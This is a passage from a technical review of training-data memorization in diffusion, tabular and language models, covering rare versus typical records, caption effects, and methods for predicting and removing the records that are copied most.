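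Gu and colleagues assigned random labels, which carried no information about the pictures, to 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and trained a diffusion model to generate a picture for a given label. About 10% of the outputs were copies when all the pictures shared a single label, compared with more than 90% when there were 1,000 random labels.

Gu and colleagues tested the extreme case by giving each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 its own label. A model without labels produced no copies at any point during training, while more than 65% of the outputs of the model with unique labels were copies. Both models used the same pictures, so the pictures' positions in the data can't explain the difference.

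Models trained with random labels copied about as much as models trained with the ten real CIFAR-10 classes. If only coverage mattered, random labels should cause more copying, because real classes group similar pictures together. The number of records per label seems to matter more than how similar those records are.

The same happened, to a lesser extent, with written prompts. Gu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion further on a small set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, captioning every photograph "a picture" in one version and adding the class name in the other. The table shows the share of outputs that were copies when they updated the whole image-generating network.

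| Training photographs | Same caption for all | Caption names the class |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 21.95% | 46.89% |
| 500 | 20.63% | 38.79% |
| 800 | 7.30% | 20.46% |
| 1,000 | 2.85% | 10.67% |
| 2,000 | 0.06% | 0.21% |

Naming the class in the caption roughly doubled the copying with 400 training photographs and more than tripled it with 1,000 or 2,000. There was little copying either way with 2,000 photographs, but each of the ten class names covered about 200 of them, whereas a unique caption would cover only one.

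### What a specific caption does

Most captions on the web are much more specific than "a picture of a dog". A caption may include a product code, a film title or a person's name that occurs nowhere else. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) credits Somepalli and colleagues with showing that such specific captions are a major cause of copying. Somepalli's team proposed training with several captions per image, or with random changes to the caption, so that no single wording is tied to one image.

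Kim and No studied how a caption leads Stable Diffusion v1.4 to a particular image. A text encoder called CLIP turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and adds one more embedding that summarises the whole caption. CLIP's training directly optimises only this summary. Stable Diffusion takes 77 embeddings, so if a caption is short, it fills the remaining places with near-copies of the summary. All the prompts previously known to produce copies of training images were shorter than 40 tokens, which leaves room for more than 30 near-copies of the summary.

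Kim and No took 458 prompts that reliably produce a copy, blanked out some of the embeddings, and compared the new output with the original one. On their similarity score, anything above 0.5 counts as a copy. The average similarity was still 0.42 when they blanked out the embeddings of the individual words. It was 0.04 when they blanked out the summary and its near-copies, leaving only the individual words. Part of that second drop reflects a general collapse in picture quality, but the first result shows that the model can come close to the same picture without the individual words.

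Exact copying largely disappears in Stable Diffusion v2.1, which no longer fills the empty places with the summary. That version also has a different text encoder, so comparing the versions gives weaker evidence than the blanking experiment. If Kim and No are right, differences in caption length could make copying more uneven, because short captions leave more empty places to fill with the repeated summary.

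A model can follow a caption closely without copying. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed how Stable Diffusion uses prompts known to produce copies. During the first steps of generation, they spread the model's attention to each position in the caption over neighbouring positions. They also reduced the weight of the filler by 90%. With both changes, doubling the weight of the words made the pictures match the prompt better, while their similarity to the training images stayed about the same. Copying therefore seems to depend less on how strongly a caption guides the model than on whether a few parts of the caption dominate.

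Some prompts can also produce copies of more than one training image. Di, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, generated 20 pictures from each of 500 prompts associated with copying and compared them with known copied images. Pictures from one prompt matched as many as 17 different training images, counting those where only the foreground or background matched. Many of the prompts came in groups with similar wording, such as advertisements for one brand of flooring. A caption like this narrows the choice to a small set of images, and the model may copy a different one each time.

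Copy counts also depend on which captions people type. A unique caption makes a copy likely only when someone types it or something close to it, so the most copied images would be those whose captions people use as prompts. Captions can't explain uneven copying in models that take neither a prompt nor a label.

### Rare text in language models

For language models, the clearest evidence that isolation matters comes from Morris and colleagues, who removed all duplicates before training. They trained a model with 20 million parameters on 65,536 short sequences of mostly English text, more than it had the capacity to memorize in full. They then scored each sequence by how rare its words were:

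rarity = average over the words of log(number of sequences ÷ number of times the word occurs)

Among sequences the model had memorized to some degree, those with rarer words were generally memorized more. Of the 20 most memorized sequences, 17 contained text in another language, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The sequence with the rarest words, a Japanese text, was the third most memorized, and the model could reproduce all of it from its first token.

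The measure partly favours this result because it excludes whatever general knowledge of the language would predict. It therefore counts little of a stock English phrase, but much of a Japanese sentence in an English collection. The model can still recite the Japanese sequence, whichever measure is used.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the texts with the highest counterfactual memorization scores were unconventional, including tables, lists and pages in several languages. One page that mixes English and Arabic scored 0.58. But the hardest texts, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, scored low because even the models trained on them failed to learn them. Scores peaked for texts of intermediate difficulty. A text can therefore be too unusual to memorize, at least for a model that sees it only a limited number of times.

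Evidence from ordinary use suggests that models are more likely to copy common text. Aerni and colleagues compared 50-character strings from chatbot answers that also appear on the web with strings of the same length that don't. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a language model has at each token. The median was 281.9 for the strings found on the web and 369.6 for the others, so the reproduced text was more predictable. Some of the reproduced strings were distinctive, though, and appeared on only a handful of pages. The researchers also examined nine of the longest reproduced strings, and six contained computer code.

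*Memory Dial* (2026) helps explain why studies disagree. It describes a training method with an adjustable pressure to memorize and compares sequences made of common, less common and rare tokens. At the lowest setting, the loss was 32.40 on the common sequences and 36.76 on the rare ones, and it remained lower on the common sequences at every setting. But when the pressure increased, the loss on the rare sequences fell by 7.07, the largest improvement of the three groups. Studies that measure how well a model predicts a text will therefore tend to favour common text, while studies that measure how much training on the text improved the prediction will tend to favour rare text.

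Text with unusual wording can also be repeated often. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) scores a passage by how much more probable its continuation becomes when the model is given the opening. Passages with web addresses, foreign characters or niche topics scored high, as did terms and conditions that companies repeat word for word. A web address consists of rare tokens but may appear on thousands of pages. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) finds that highly structured text makes up the largest share of what most models memorize. It also finds memorized sequences with low token frequencies and unmemorized ones with high frequencies, so rarity is at best a partial predictor of memorization.

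Even when a model memorizes rare text best, it may not copy that text often, because it seldom generates the opening. For example, a model trained almost entirely on English will rarely begin a memorized Japanese sequence unless someone supplies the first token.

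## Records made of common features

A record unlike the others may be easier to recognise when copied without being easier to learn. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* that diffusion models copy typical records first, even when no record has a duplicate. A typical portrait might combine a hairstyle, an expression and a pose that each occur in many other portraits, though never all together.

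They compared three hypotheses about the order in which a model starts copying its records. The first is that outliers come first. Once a model generates ordinary records well, the unusual ones account for most of the remaining loss, so they should dominate the later gradient steps, as they do in classifiers. The second is that records with common features come first, because each training step on one record also teaches the model features that other records share. The third is that rarity makes no difference, and a model starts copying all its records at about the same time. Much of the research on diffusion models treats copying this way. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) describes findings that the number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the training set, which gives one starting time for the whole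 set.

### A grammar with known rarities

Nobody knows exactly how common each feature of a photograph is, so Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced this grammar, the Random Hierarchy Model. It builds a string in levels, replacing each symbol with a group of symbols at the next level until the last level gives the finished string. Each symbol has several rules, one for each group that can replace it. In the original version, all rules are equally likely, so no string is rarer than another. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) made some rules more likely than others.

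A small version, with two levels of rules and groups of two, shows how this works. The table gives the rules for three of its symbols.

| Symbol | Pairs it can turn into |
|---|---|
| a | df (60%), dd (30%), fd (10%) |
| d | hh, gi, hg (a third each) |
| f | ig, ii, gh (a third each) |

Suppose a string starts from a, which turns into df. If d then becomes hh and f becomes gh, the result is hhgh, with a probability of 0.6 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1 in 15. If a turns into fd instead and the later choices are the same, the result is ghhh, with a probability of 1 in 90. Both strings are valid under the grammar, but the first is six times as likely. The logarithm of a string's probability, called the log-likelihood, measures how typical the string is.

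The strings in the experiments were 16 letters long and built with four levels of rules, with six symbols at each level and four rules per symbol. Building one string takes 15 choices of rule, one at the top level and then two, four and eight at the levels below. At one level, the probability of a symbol's k-th rule was proportional to k^(−α), and at the other levels all rules were equally likely. With α = 1, the four rules for a symbol at the unequal level have probabilities of 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%.

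About 6.44 billion strings fit this grammar, and the training set contained 20,000 distinct ones. Since the data are letters, the noise replaces letters with random ones, and the network learns to restore the originals. At each checkpoint, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues generated 100,000 strings and looked for exact matches with the training set. With α = 1, a model that followed the grammar perfectly and copied nothing would produce fewer than three accidental matches per checkpoint. Exact matching also avoids the distance-ratio test's bias towards isolated records.

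### When each string first appears

For each training string, the researchers recorded the first checkpoint at which it appeared among the outputs. More likely strings appeared earlier on average, and the average time fell roughly linearly as log-likelihood rose, in models with 25 million and 409 million parameters. They plot this trend but don't state its slope, so it's unclear how much earlier the more likely strings appear. The averages also leave out strings that never appear. If rare strings are missing more often than common ones, the averages understate how much later rare strings appear.

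The time of a string's first copy is closely related to its copy count. If every output were a copy and the model copied all strings equally often, each string would appear about five times in 100,000 outputs. A string is therefore likely to first appear once the model copies it at around a fifth of that rate, or about once in 100,000 outputs. If common strings reach this point earlier, their copy counts must be higher for part of the training. The outputs confirm that they do, since the strings copied at early checkpoints had a high average likelihood, which fell as the model began to copy rarer ones.

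By this account, the skew should fade if training continues long enough, because the exact solution copies every unique record equally often. Within 4,000 passes through the data, more than 95% of the largest model's outputs were copies. If developers stopped training earlier, the skew would remain.

The pattern had one exception. When the unequal rules were at the top level, common strings did not appear earlier than rare ones.

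| Level with unequal rules | Unequal choices per string | Likeliest string compared with least likely, α = 1 | Common strings first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 4 times as likely | No |
| Second | 2 | 16 times | Yes |
| Third | 4 | 256 times | Yes |
| Bottom | 8 | 65,536 times | Yes |

Part of the reason may be that there is little to detect, since the most likely string at the top level is only four times as likely as the least likely. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also suggest that their checkpoints may have been too far apart. Their other explanation is that a diffusion model can learn that several pairs come from the same hidden symbol because the pairs occur in similar surroundings. The top symbol covers the whole string and has no surroundings, so the model may never represent it.

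Shared parts may also explain why some strings are copied more often than others. Each string consists of two eight-letter halves, and the grammar allows 98,304 different halves. The 20,000 training strings contain 40,000 halves, so many occur more than once. When the unequal rules are at the second level and α is 1, a string built with the likeliest rules shares a half with about 1.6 other training strings on average, compared with about 0.4 for a string built with the least likely rules. Typical strings therefore have more partial duplicates, even though every string is unique. Unequal rules at the top level change which halves go together but have much less effect on how often each half occurs.

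If this is right, the common-features hypothesis extends the explanation from repeated data. Removing duplicate records does nothing about repeated parts.

### Why more varied data take longer to copy

The same idea makes a prediction about whole datasets. Suppose the rarity r of a record follows an exponential distribution with density p(r) = α·e^(−αr), where a larger α means fewer rare records. Suppose also that the time to the first copy is proportional to p(r)^β. If common records come first, β is negative, and if rare records come first, it is positive. Averaging over the dataset gives

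average time ∝ α^β / (1 + β)

Doubling α shortens the average time by 29% when β = −0.5 and lengthens it by 41% when β = 0.5. In the experiments, larger values of α led to earlier copying, as the common-features hypothesis predicts.

This is weaker evidence about the order of copying than the times for individual strings. A less varied dataset gives a model less to learn, so copying might start sooner even if the order were random. The result does agree with the experiment by Gu and colleagues, in which the model could copy slightly fewer pictures when more varied pictures of dogs were mixed into its training set.

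Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also varied which level had the unequal rules. With α = 2, copying started latest when these rules were at the top level, although the models learned to generate valid new strings at about the same time in each case. They conclude that variety in abstract features, such as the class of an object, delays copying more than variety in details.

But these datasets also differ in variety. Unequal rules make one choice per string more predictable when they are at the top level, and eight when they are at the bottom. The effective number of strings, meaning the number of equally likely strings that would give the same entropy, is about 30 times larger for the dataset with unequal rules at the top. A fair test of abstraction would adjust α at each level until the datasets had equal entropy.

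### Copying parts of a record

A model can reuse parts of its training records without reproducing any record in full. To detect this, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues checked how many of the generated half-strings also occurred in the training set. A raw count would be misleading, because a model that follows the grammar will generate some of the same halves by chance. These chance matches are more frequent for common rules, because the training set contains a larger share of their possible halves.

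Their correction treats the model as a mixture. For a given symbol and rule, the model copies a half from the training set with probability λ and otherwise draws evenly from all valid halves. Let f be the share of valid halves that occur in the training set. A copied half is always in the training set, and a fresh one is there with probability f. If the model generates N_g halves with this rule, the expected number that match the training set is

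N_c = N_g · (λ + (1 − λ) · f)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in λ gives N_c − N_g·f = λ · N_g·(1 − f), and so

λ = (N_c − N_g·f) / (N_g·(1 − f))

The numerator is the number of matches beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the largest value it could have.

With α = 1 at the second level, the training set would contain roughly 54% of the valid halves for the likeliest rule and 18% for the least likely. Suppose a model generates 1,000 halves with each rule:

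| Rule | Share of valid halves in training set (f) | Matches (N_c) | Matches expected by chance | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 0.54 | 632 | 540 | 92 / 460 = 0.2 |
| Least likely | 0.18 | 344 | 180 | 164 / 820 = 0.2 |

After the correction, the amount of copying is the same, even though the raw match rate is much higher for the most likely rule (63% versus 34%).

In the trained models, λ rose for the halves built with each rule before any copying of whole strings was detectable, and it rose fastest for the most common rules. It also rose in a small model whose whole-string copies barely reached 10% after 100,000 passes. A copy count of zero therefore doesn't mean that a model has reused nothing from a record. However, λ measures an excess of training halves, whatever the cause, so a model that had failed to learn some of the valid halves missing from its training set would also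 score above zero.

Experiments on photographs have found a similar early drift towards the training data. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained pairs of models on separate sets of 1,024 portraits and generated images from the same starting noise. The two models' outputs first became more alike during training, then less alike as each model's images took on features of its own training portraits. This divergence began while the loss on held-out portraits was still falling, and fewer than one output in 1,000 counted as a copy under the distance-ratio test. Garnier-Brun and colleagues argue that models learn coarse structure in much the same way from any sample of the data, while finer details depend more on the particular records. They didn't examine which portraits contributed the most features.

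### A test on portraits

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether typical photographs are also copied first. They trained a diffusion model with 109 million parameters on 10,000 CelebA portraits at 64 by 64 pixels, generated 50,000 images at each checkpoint, and applied the distance-ratio test with the usual threshold of 1/3.

CelebA labels each portrait as having or lacking 40 attributes, such as baldness or lipstick. Each portrait's typicality was estimated from these labels, leaving out two attributes that were unreliable or hard to see after cropping. The estimate accounts for how common each attribute is and which attributes tend to occur together. Baldness, for example, is rare overall but much more common among men.

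Copies eventually made up 29.2% of the outputs, and portraits with more likely combinations of attributes tended to appear earlier. For a model trained on 1,000 portraits, copies reached 98% of the outputs and followed the same general trend, with a slight upturn that did not appear in the grammar experiments.

The portrait result is less direct evidence than the grammar result. The attributes describe the person but leave out most of the background and lighting, so a portrait with ordinary attributes may still be an unusual image. Some portraits probably had no recorded copy. Even if the model trained on 10,000 portraits had copied all of them equally often, about 23% would have been missing from the 14,600 copies at a checkpoint where 29.2% of generated images were copies. The bias of the distance-ratio test is less of a concern here, because it works against the reported trend if portraits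 with common attributes also lie in crowded parts of the data.

### Can both findings be right?

In the experiments by Merger and Goldt, outputs near isolated photographs were the most likely to be copies. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues | Merger and Goldt |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | First checkpoint at which a record appears | Share of the outputs nearest to a record that are copies |
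| Measure of rarity | Rule probabilities for strings, attributes for portraits | Pixel distance to the 10 nearest training pictures |
| Test for a copy | Exact match for strings, distance ratio for portraits | Distance ratio |
| Training stage | Checkpoints throughout training | After a million training steps |

The findings could be consistent because they concern different outcomes. When few outputs fall near a picture, a high share of them can be copies even if the number of copies is low. The model may therefore copy a typical portrait more often and earlier than an isolated one, even though the isolated portrait has the higher share.

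This works only if each typical portrait attracts more outputs than an atypical one. Merger and Goldt's theory gives no reason to expect that, because in it the model starts from every record equally often. The difference might come from hubness, or from a model's tendency to generate common features too often when it begins to copy. Merger and Goldt could check by reporting how many times the model copied each picture, alongside the share.

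The studies may also disagree partly because they measure rarity differently. A portrait of a smiling young woman with no hat may be typical in its attributes but isolated in pixels because she stands in front of a crowded shop window. If the model copies the portrait early, the result is evidence for common features in the attribute study but for isolation in the pixel study. Sorting the same portraits by both measures would separate the two effects.

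It would not resolve the conflict over hats. Portraits with hats tend to be unusual by both measures, so if models copy typical portraits first, they should tend to copy those with hats late. But Merger and Goldt's models copied them at a higher rate. Both studies used the distance-ratio test on portraits, so a difference in how they identified copies can't explain the conflict either. Hats could be an exception to the general trend, and neither study reports when its models first copied portraits with hats.

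The training stages are hard to compare because Merger and Goldt's models made 5,000 passes through their 20,000 portraits, at ten times the other study's learning rate. But a difference in stage would not by itself explain the conflicting results. If the bumps of probability in Merger and Goldt's theory narrow during training, isolated records separate from their neighbours first, so they should become recognisable as copies first, but the grammar experiments found the opposite order.

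Both accounts could still be partly right if the bumps narrow at different speeds. Local coverage would determine how narrow a record's bump must be before its outputs count as copies, and familiar parts would help the network reach that width sooner. Nobody has tested this combination.

Other evidence about outliers is easier to reconcile because it concerns what a model stores rather than what it generates. López Amado and colleagues added pictures from four sources to a CIFAR-10 training set: CIFAR-10 itself, other classes of objects, photographed house numbers and coloured handwritten digits. Their models copied the added pictures only after about eight repeats, and this threshold was about the same for all four sources. But when the researchers tested how well each picture survived repeated noise removal, they found that the models had retained many pictures they never generated.

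| Source of the added pictures | Share of never-generated pictures that the model had retained |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 88.2% |
| House numbers | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.6% |
| Other classes of objects | 22.0% |

The test wrongly flags about 5% of pictures that were not in the training set, so the figures for digits and house numbers are far above chance.

Their theory explains why isolation matters more for storage than for generation. Take a record that makes up a small share θ of the training data, with all the other data at distance d. In the exact solution, the highest noise level at which the record keeps a stable point of its own is approximately

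d / √(2 · log(1/θ))

Doubling the distance doubles this level. Repeating the record raises it only slightly; in a numerical check on the exact solution, 32 copies raised it by a factor of 1.26. But the chance that the exact solution generates the record depends on θ, not on d. An outlier can therefore be stable inside a model but almost never appear in its outputs.

This doesn't settle the disagreement over portraits, where both studies examined outputs. The evidence favors typical records as the first to appear among a model's outputs, because exact matching found them directly among strings whose rarity was known. No study has yet compared the copy counts of isolated and typical photographs.

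### Several causes at once

These explanations need not compete for every record. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, propose that language models memorize different passages for different reasons. They studied Pythia models of several sizes and counted a passage as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced exactly the next 32. They sorted the memorized passages into three categories:

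- Recitation covers passages with at least six duplicates in the training data, such as software licences and Bible verses.
- Reconstruction covers passages that follow a simple pattern, such as a list of consecutive numbers. A model could complete these without having seen them.
- Recollection covers everything else, mostly passages that occur only a few times and follow no such pattern.

| Category | Passages memorized, 70 million parameters | Passages memorized, 12 billion parameters | Increase |
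|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 362,550 | 1,566,369 | 4.3 times |
| Reconstruction | 30,430 | 55,114 | 1.8 times |
| Recollection | 18,468 | 249,733 | 13.5 times |

In the largest model, recitation accounts for about 84% of the memorized passages, reconstruction for 3% and recollection for 13%. These shares come from the counts, which don't match the percentages printed beside them for this model. Repetition is the main factor, but recollection grows fastest with model size.

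The factors that predict memorization differ between the categories. Each additional duplicate makes memorization more likely among rarely repeated passages, but further duplicates make little difference beyond the threshold of six. Rarely repeated passages are also more likely to be memorized if they contain no rare tokens. This resembles the finding for strings that, without heavy repetition, text made of common parts is more likely to be memorized. In contrast, the most memorized sequences in experiments by Morris and colleagues had rare words, but their score subtracts what general knowledge of the language would predict.

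The boundary between recitation and recollection is less clear than the definitions suggest. Many of the recollected passages are legal or religious texts. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model learned them from slightly different versions, such as other translations of the same verse, which a count of exact duplicates would miss.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, doubt that recollection is a separate process. They trained small image classifiers to identify a passage's category from a language model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. They scored the classifiers by F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most members of a category and makes few false identifications. With unmemorized passages as a fourth category, the lowest F1 score for any of Prashanth and colleagues' categories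 was 64.7%, and the classifiers often confused recollection with the others.

A simpler division worked better, raising the lowest F1 score to 89.0%. It separates unmemorized passages, passages that the model can largely guess from the opening, and all other memorized passages, which Dentan and colleagues call recalled. Fewer categories make the task easier, but the improvement remains after adjusting for that. On a scale from random guessing to perfect classification, the earlier division scores 53% and the simpler one 84%. The model relied more on its lower layers for guessed passages and on its upper layers for recalled ones, whether or not the recalled passages had many duplicates.

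These results cover only the attention weights of Pythia models. They are good evidence that a model retrieves rare and heavily repeated passages in similar ways, but weaker evidence about why it memorized them. A licence that occurs 1,000 times and a verse that occurs four times could produce the same attention pattern even if the model memorized the licence because it was repeated and the verse because its wording was familiar.

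## Predicting and removing the most-copied records

If developers could recognise the most-copied records early in training, they could stop and restart without them. Fang and colleagues (2025) built such a method for tables after following individual rows through training.

### How the most-copied rows behave during training

Fang and colleagues generated rows from the model at intervals during training and noted which training rows it had copied. They counted a forget event each time the model copied a row at one check but not at the next. They then compared the most-copied 5% of rows with the rest.

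In all three tables, the top 5% were first copied slightly earlier and had more forget events, which also came earlier. The table shows the gap in timing between the two groups' forget events, measured in epochs, or passes through the training data.

| Table | Largest gap between the groups' cumulative shares of forget events | Same gap in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers | 8.36 percentage points | about 650 epochs |
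| Default | 4.66 points | about 140 epochs |
| Adult | 1.28 points | about 40 epochs |

Fang and colleagues describe the top rows as volatile and sensitive to changes in the model's parameters. But a higher copying rate would produce the same pattern in a model that never changed. Suppose such a model copies row A 0.2 times per check on average and row B once per check. By chance, row A would have at least one copy at 18% of the checks and row B at 63%. The first copy would come after about 5.5 checks for row A and 1.6 for row B. Over 100 checks, row A would have about 15 forget events and row B about 23.

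Language models sometimes lose the ability to reproduce a record and later regain it. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each once, and trained GPT-2 XL further on that text. At regular checkpoints, they gave the model the same 25,000 prompts and always took the most probable next token, so random sampling could not affect the results. The model still stopped producing some addresses and later produced them again.

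The model also first produced some addresses long after it had seen them in training. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases and repeated the last stretch of training before each one, leaving out the text that shared names with the address. The model then produced only 10 of the addresses. Whether a model copies a record at a given moment can therefore depend on what it has just learned from other records.

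### Predicting which rows will be copied most

Fang and colleagues also tested how well a row's behaviour early in training predicts whether it will end up among the most copied. They report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen row from the top group gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen row from outside it. Guessing gives 50% and perfect prediction gives 100%. The AUC was 73.8% on Default, 76.5% on Adult and 80.1% on Shoppers.

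These values are well above chance, but too low to pick out individual rows reliably. Suppose the top group is a tenth of the table and the risk scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. If a developer flagged the highest-scoring tenth of rows, only 30% to 39% of them would belong to the top group, compared with 10% of rows chosen at random.

Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because, with about 0.3 copies per row, many rows reach the top group by luck, which no early signal can predict. Luck alone can also make copy counts uneven, but no score could get an AUC above 50% if the model copied all rows at the same rate, so the AUC is better evidence of a lasting difference between rows than the histogram of copy counts. That difference could still come from the layout of the table, since a row with an unusually large copy region would collect accidental matches both early and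 late. Some of the agreement may also come from overlapping data, since Fang and colleagues describe the target as the copying frequency observed during training, which could include the early checks used for the prediction.

### What the early score measures

The early signal is a score called Mem-AUC, which is unrelated to the AUC above. For each training row, it takes the outputs that have this row as their nearest record, finds the share with a distance ratio below a threshold τ, and averages that share over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

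Mem-AUC = ∫₀¹ (share of these outputs with ratio below τ) dτ

An output with ratio r counts for every threshold above r and for none below it, so it contributes 1 − r to the integral. Averaging over the outputs gives

Mem-AUC = 1 − average distance ratio of the outputs nearest to the row

The score therefore measures how close the outputs are, not how many there are. A row with a single output at a ratio of 0.1 has a score of 0.9 and a copy count of 1, while a row with 20 outputs, all at a ratio of 0.25, has a copy count of 20 but a score of only 0.75.

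Mem-AUC can also be high without any copying. For fresh draws from data that vary in d dimensions, the average ratio is d/(d + 1), so the score is 1/(d + 1). This gives 0.5 for one dimension and 0.17 for five.

Fang and colleagues report that the average score of the top 10% of rows spikes early in training, while the scores of the other rows rise slowly. They interpret the spike as a brief period of intense memorization. But the score ignores the number of outputs, so the spike may instead have occurred because the few outputs near these rows happened to lie far from any other row.

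### Loss curvature

Sule and colleagues tried to predict copying in image models without generating any outputs. They used the curvature of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the pixels change. It is the sum of the squared second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of pixels.

Average curvature over the training set rose with the share of outputs that were copies. On the celebrity portraits, the averages for training and held-out images diverged at about the step where copying began to accelerate. A developer could use this gap to decide when to stop training. On ImageNet, however, the gap peaked at around 100,000 steps, when most of the models were already copying heavily. Sule and colleagues say a better statistic is needed to find when copying begins.

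Curvature failed as a predictor for single images. Once the model was copying all its training portraits, a portrait's curvature did not predict its copy count. On ImageNet, images copied at least once at a given checkpoint generally had higher curvature than the others, but the separation varied with the checkpoint and training set size.

One possible reason is that, in the exact solution, the bump of probability around every unique record contains the same total probability, however narrow it is. If curvature mainly reflects the bump's width, it could help show whether outputs near a record are recognisable as copies, but not how many of those outputs the model generates.

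Sule and colleagues therefore turned to their counterfactual measure, the change in a record's log-probability when training includes it. They could not compute this for every image, so they derived a bound on a related quantity, the change M in the training loss on the record:

|M| ≤ C + (3/2)·κ·d² + (2/3)·ρ·d³ + ε·d

The distance to the nearest other record is d, and κ is the curvature of the loss at the record in a model trained without it. The constant ρ limits how quickly the curvature changes from place to place, ε is small when the model fits its training data closely, and C limits how much the loss can differ between two records. The bound allows a larger effect for isolated records, which have a large d, and for records with a large κ.

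An upper bound can show that a record with low curvature and a close neighbour can't change the loss by much more than C, but not that a record with high curvature is memorized. Even the first conclusion may be uninformative, because C can grow in proportion to the number of training records. One step of the proof also replaces the size of the curvature matrix with its square, which is valid only if the size is at least 1. Sule and colleagues call the bound a plausibility argument.

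As a check, they retrained two ImageNet models without the ten images each had copied most. For most of training, curvature at the missing images roughly followed the difference in loss between the full and reduced models. Near the end, when the full model was copying most heavily, curvature rose while the difference kept moving in the opposite direction.

### Better predictions for text

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, predicted memorization before the target model had seen the fine-tuning data, the smaller dataset on which an existing model is trained further. They fine-tuned models on a million sequences at a time and counted a sequence as memorized if the model, given 50 tokens, produced exactly the next 50. They excluded sequences that the original model could already reproduce.

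They trained their classifier on the results of one fine-tuning run and then used it to score new sequences for later runs. Its inputs are how well a sequence compresses, how well the original model predicts it, and how much a single gradient step on the sequence would improve that prediction. The table shows results for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. For the AUC, they removed duplicates, so repetition can't explain the accuracy. For the last column, they scored a separate million sequences with duplicates left in.

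| Text | Share memorized | AUC | Memorized sequences found in the riskiest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.053% | 0.999 | 97.9% |
| Web pages | 0.015% | 0.997 | 94.6% |
| Mathematics | 0.31% | 0.983 | 73.5% |
| Computer code | 2.56% | 0.944 | 32.8% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.09% | 0.900 | 7.2% |

The figure for code is better than it looks, because if 2.56% of the sequences are memorized, the riskiest 1% can contain at most about 39% of them. For conversations the limit is about 24%, so the classifier did much worse there.

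Even an accurate predictor raises false alarms when memorization is rare. Among the 0.1% of web sequences flagged as riskiest, memorized ones were about 380 times as common as in the whole set, but still made up less than 6%. Memorization was hardest to predict for sequences that the original model predicted poorly and whose predictions barely improved after a single gradient step.

A classifier trained on one kind of text and one family of models also worked on others. It computes risk from the new model's own loss and gradients, so it can transfer even if the models memorize different sequences.

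Predicting memorization in the main training run is harder because there is no finished model to measure. *Position* lists it as an open problem, since nobody can yet take a dataset in a fixed order and predict, without training a large model on it, which sequences the model will memorize. One difficulty is that models seem to absorb text most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training, rather than at the start, when they have the most unused capacity.

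Measurements taken during training help predict which records a model will memorize. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* combines a sequence's loss with measures of how other training steps affect it, including how easily they make the model forget it. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the combination classified 88.3% of sequences correctly after 10,000 steps, compared with 77.3% for loss alone. Loss was a weaker early predictor in larger models.

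All these text predictions are about whether a model can complete a record when given its opening. They don't estimate how often the model would produce that record when generating freely.

### Removing rows early

Fang and colleagues call their method for tables DynamicCut. It has four steps:

1. Train the model for a warm-up period and compute every row's Mem-AUC once every ten epochs.
2. For each row, average the highest tenth of these values.
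3. Remove the 10% of rows with the highest averages.
4. Train a new model on the remaining rows.

The second step may make the result depend on frequency again. If each check uses about one output per row, a row that is often the nearest record gets more chances at a high value.

The table shows memorization ratios before and after DynamicCut, in percent. CTGAN is a GAN for tables and TVAE is a VAE.

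| Table | TabDDPM | CTGAN | TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 19.33 → 18.69 | 12.83 → 12.60 | 17.22 → 16.75 |
| Shoppers | 31.37 → 29.41 | 19.80 → 19.64 | 23.17 → 22.65 |
| Adult | 31.01 → 26.80 | 21.68 → 16.64 | 30.78 → 25.93 |

All nine ratios fell. On Default and Shoppers, each fall was smaller than the standard deviation of at least one of the two figures, so the evidence there is weak. On Adult, the falls were clear for all three models.

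But a fall alone doesn't show that the early scores identified the right rows, because removing any tenth of the table might have done the same. In the paper's earlier experiment on Adult, TabDDPM's ratio was 26.35% after a random tenth of the rows was removed, slightly lower than the 26.80% with DynamicCut. Ranking the rows by how often a finished model copied them worked much better, with a ratio of 19.35%.

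The random-removal result has no error bars, and the 0.45-point difference is well within DynamicCut's standard deviation of 1.03 points. But the five unmodified runs had a standard deviation of only 0.18 points, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the five-point fall after random removal. Whatever caused that fall could also have caused DynamicCut's. Fang and colleagues don't report random removal for the other tables or models. Their results therefore don't show that DynamicCut is better than deleting rows at random.

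### Combining removal with mixed rows

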